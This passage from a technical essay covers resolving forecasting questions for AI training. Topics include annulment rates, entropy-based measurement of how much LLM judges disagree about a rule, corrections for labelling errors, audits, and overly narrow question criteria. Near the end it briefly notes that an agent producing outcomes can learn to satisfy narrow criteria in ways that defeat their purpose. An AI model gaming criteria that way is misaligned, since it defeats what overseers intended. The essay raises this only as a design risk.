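Bosse and colleagues estimate, from three annulments in a sample of 100, that 3.9% of their finished questions needed annulling, compared with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. The comparison is encouraging but rough, because the estimate's 95% interval includes the Metaculus rate. Their questions also all closed within about three months, while many on Metaculus stay open for years, which gives sources more time to disappear. Because they didn't resolve the rejected drafts, nobody can tell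 how much of the low rate is due to the filters.

All three annulments happened because data was missing, not because the wording was vague. In two cases, the permitted sources had never published the data. The resolvability check should have caught those two, so even an agent told to open the source can miss a gap in it. A default ruling for missing data would have settled all three.

The filters require many agent runs. Each draft question needs one agent to refine it and four to assess it, the fourth of which makes a trial forecast to see whether the question is trivial. This comes to about 47 runs for every question kept. The filters also favor events with good public records, so a policy trained on the remaining questions gets less practice with obscure events.

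### Measuring ambiguity by disagreement

Several readers independently giving the same answer is stronger evidence that a question is clear than a single agent's opinion that it is. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to measure how clear rules are. Five open language models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from the written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude.

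Their measure is the entropy of the judges' answers. If P(y) is the share of judges who give answer y, then

$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y).$$

With base-2 logarithms and two possible answers, D is 0 when five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them. These figures partly reflect mistakes by the judges. If five judges each independently got clear cases wrong 13% of the time, they would still fail to agree unanimously in half of those cases.

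He and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell every judge how to interpret the rule: narrowly, broadly, or by one of ten more specific principles from legal practice. They tested this on the five most disputed rules. Judges without an instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. The best instruction depended on the rule, though, and for the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few of the twelve reduced disagreement.

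The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. Twelve copies of one model, each with a different instruction for interpreting the text, judged the same cases, and another program revised the wording to reduce their disagreement. The revised wording also made a panel of judges significantly more consistent. Neither result shows that the judges became more accurate, since five judges who must all read a rule narrowly may agree on something its author never meant.

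A developer could adapt the method to forecasting questions by inventing possible outcomes before the event. For the suit market, one might be "Zelensky wears a black jacket and matching trousers, without a tie, and two newspapers call it a suit." Several models would then rule on it. Because the models would all have the same facts, their disagreement would come mainly from the wording, and the drafter could add a definition while it was still fair. In the test by Wen and colleagues, models given only a market's rules and dates could hardly predict whether a dispute would follow. Concrete cases might make this easier, but this is a guess, and the drafter would still have to think of the right cases.

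### After the event

Some questions will still be unclear at resolution time. The right response depends on whether the resolver is missing evidence or a definition.

If two resolvers agree on the facts but disagree about what a word means, more searching won't help, and the developer should annul the question. Someone who can't see the policy's forecasts should make that decision, so that bad scores don't influence it. The developer should also record a reason for each annulment. If most of them come from one subject or one source, the developer can fix the template instead of repeatedly annulling the same kind of question.

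If the evidence is missing, the resolver should abstain, and the question can go to the fallback source or a second resolver. For subjects where rulings are too unreliable to use, a developer could train the agent on grades of its search and reasoning instead, as Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) did in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*.

Developers can give questions less weight in training when the resolver is unsure of the ruling. This preserves some of the questions' information, but it can skew the base rate in the same way as discarding them. Suppose 30 of 100 events occur, and yes rulings get a weight of 0.8 because the resolver is less sure of them, while no rulings get a weight of 1. The weighted share of yes answers is then about 26% instead of 30%.

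When the doubt is about facts, it is better to use the resolver's probability as the label. In the earlier example, the event had a 30% chance and the search found only half of such events, so an empty search still left an 18% chance that the event had happened. If the program records 0.18 instead of 0, the average label is 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.18, or about 0.30, which is the correct probability. This requires the resolver's probabilities to be well calibrated, and in Kota's tests the models' stated confidence was almost useless when they disagreed. It also doesn't work for ambiguous wording, because a label of 0.6 for "probably a meeting" would teach the policy to predict how readers use the word "meeting".

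**Correcting for known errors.** A developer who knows the resolver's false-negative rate a and false-positive rate b can correct the labels before training instead of the forecasts afterwards, by replacing each label y with

$$\tilde y = \frac{y-b}{1-a-b}.$$

In the bitcoin example, where the resolver misses 40% of sales and never invents one, the correction changes a yes label to 1.67 and leaves a no label at 0. The resolver rules yes 18% of the time, so the average corrected label is 0.30, the true probability. With the Brier score and no division by the standard deviation, the average update is then the same as with correct labels.

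The correction makes the labels noisier. In this example, their variance is 0.41, compared with 0.21 for correct labels. The correction can also make the average label less accurate if the assumed error rates are wrong. If the resolver really misses only 10% of sales, the average corrected label is 0.45, which is much further from 0.3 than the uncorrected 0.27.

Auditors can estimate the two error rates by ruling on a random sample of questions without seeing the resolver's answers. They should sample the yes and no rulings separately, since even a small error rate among the no rulings can mean that a large share of the events that happened were ruled no. Suppose auditors checked 100 of the 436 yes rulings and 100 of the 1,058 no rulings from the resolver that Bosse and colleagues tested, and found 2 wrong yes rulings and 5 wrong no rulings. That would imply that about 53 of 480 events were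 wrongly ruled no, so a would be 11% and b would be just under 1%.

At 13 minutes a question, this audit would take about 43 hours. Its estimate would still be very uncertain, because finding 5 errors in 100 "no" rulings is consistent with a value of *a* from about 4% to 22%. That estimate is precise enough to reveal a serious problem but hardly enough for the correction formula. A larger audit that covered subjects separately would be more useful, since resolvers miss obscure events more often.

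Each label should be stored with the exact criteria that applied when the policy made its forecast, the ruling, the reasons for it, the date and a saved copy of the evidence. If somebody rewords a question while it is open, as Kalshi did with its flight-cancellation contracts, the developer can grade earlier forecasts by the old text or drop them. The log takes little storage, and when an auditor finds a mistake, the developer can use the log to trace every label that relied on the same source or interpretation of the criteria.

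The log can also supply precedents. He et al. point out that courts limit inconsistency by following their earlier rulings, and a resolver could similarly look up how it treated the last question about a "meeting". But if the first ruling was wrong, following it makes the error systematic, so auditors should check precedents before the resolver follows them.

### When a clear question is too narrow

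A drafter can remove ambiguity by asking about something easier to measure than what they care about. Bosse and colleagues recommend this in their instructions to the question-writing agent. Since "war" is hard to define, the agent could replace a question about war between China and Taiwan with one about whether either country will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. The agent should stay faithful to the original question if possible, but clear resolution and the other criteria take priority.

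The missile question is far easier to resolve, but it isn't the same question. China could blockade Taiwan or seize an outlying island without firing a missile, while one exchange of fire followed by a truce would count. The example also changes the deadline from 2027 to 2025, presumably by accident. A check for ambiguity would not catch this change, because the new date is clear.

For a forecaster, this loss is usually tolerable. The policy still learns something true about the world, and a developer can ask several narrow questions that each miss different things, such as questions about missiles, a blockade and troops landing. Anyone who uses the forecasts needs to know exactly which questions were asked, because a 5% forecast for a missile attack doesn't mean that the chance of war is 5%.

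Narrow criteria are more dangerous when an agent produces the outcome itself, because it can learn to meet them in ways that defeat their purpose. A broad standard, such as the "reasonable client" in the Remote Labor Index, may then be better even though it leaves more to dispute.

A drafter can measure how much a narrower question leaves out by applying it to past cases. If historians count 20 of 50 past crises as wars, and the missile rule picks out 15 of those plus 3 others, the rule misses a quarter of the wars, and a sixth of the crises it counts were not wars. Auditors can run a similar check on current questions by answering the original, looser question for part of their sample. They will disagree about some answers, but if most think a war has begun and the label is 0, the criterion needs rewriting.

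He and colleagues include a penalty for undesirable rewrites in their mathematical definition of a good rule, and suggest basing the penalty on length, readability or the number of edits. Counting edits gives limited protection, since changing 2027 to 2025 alters only one character.
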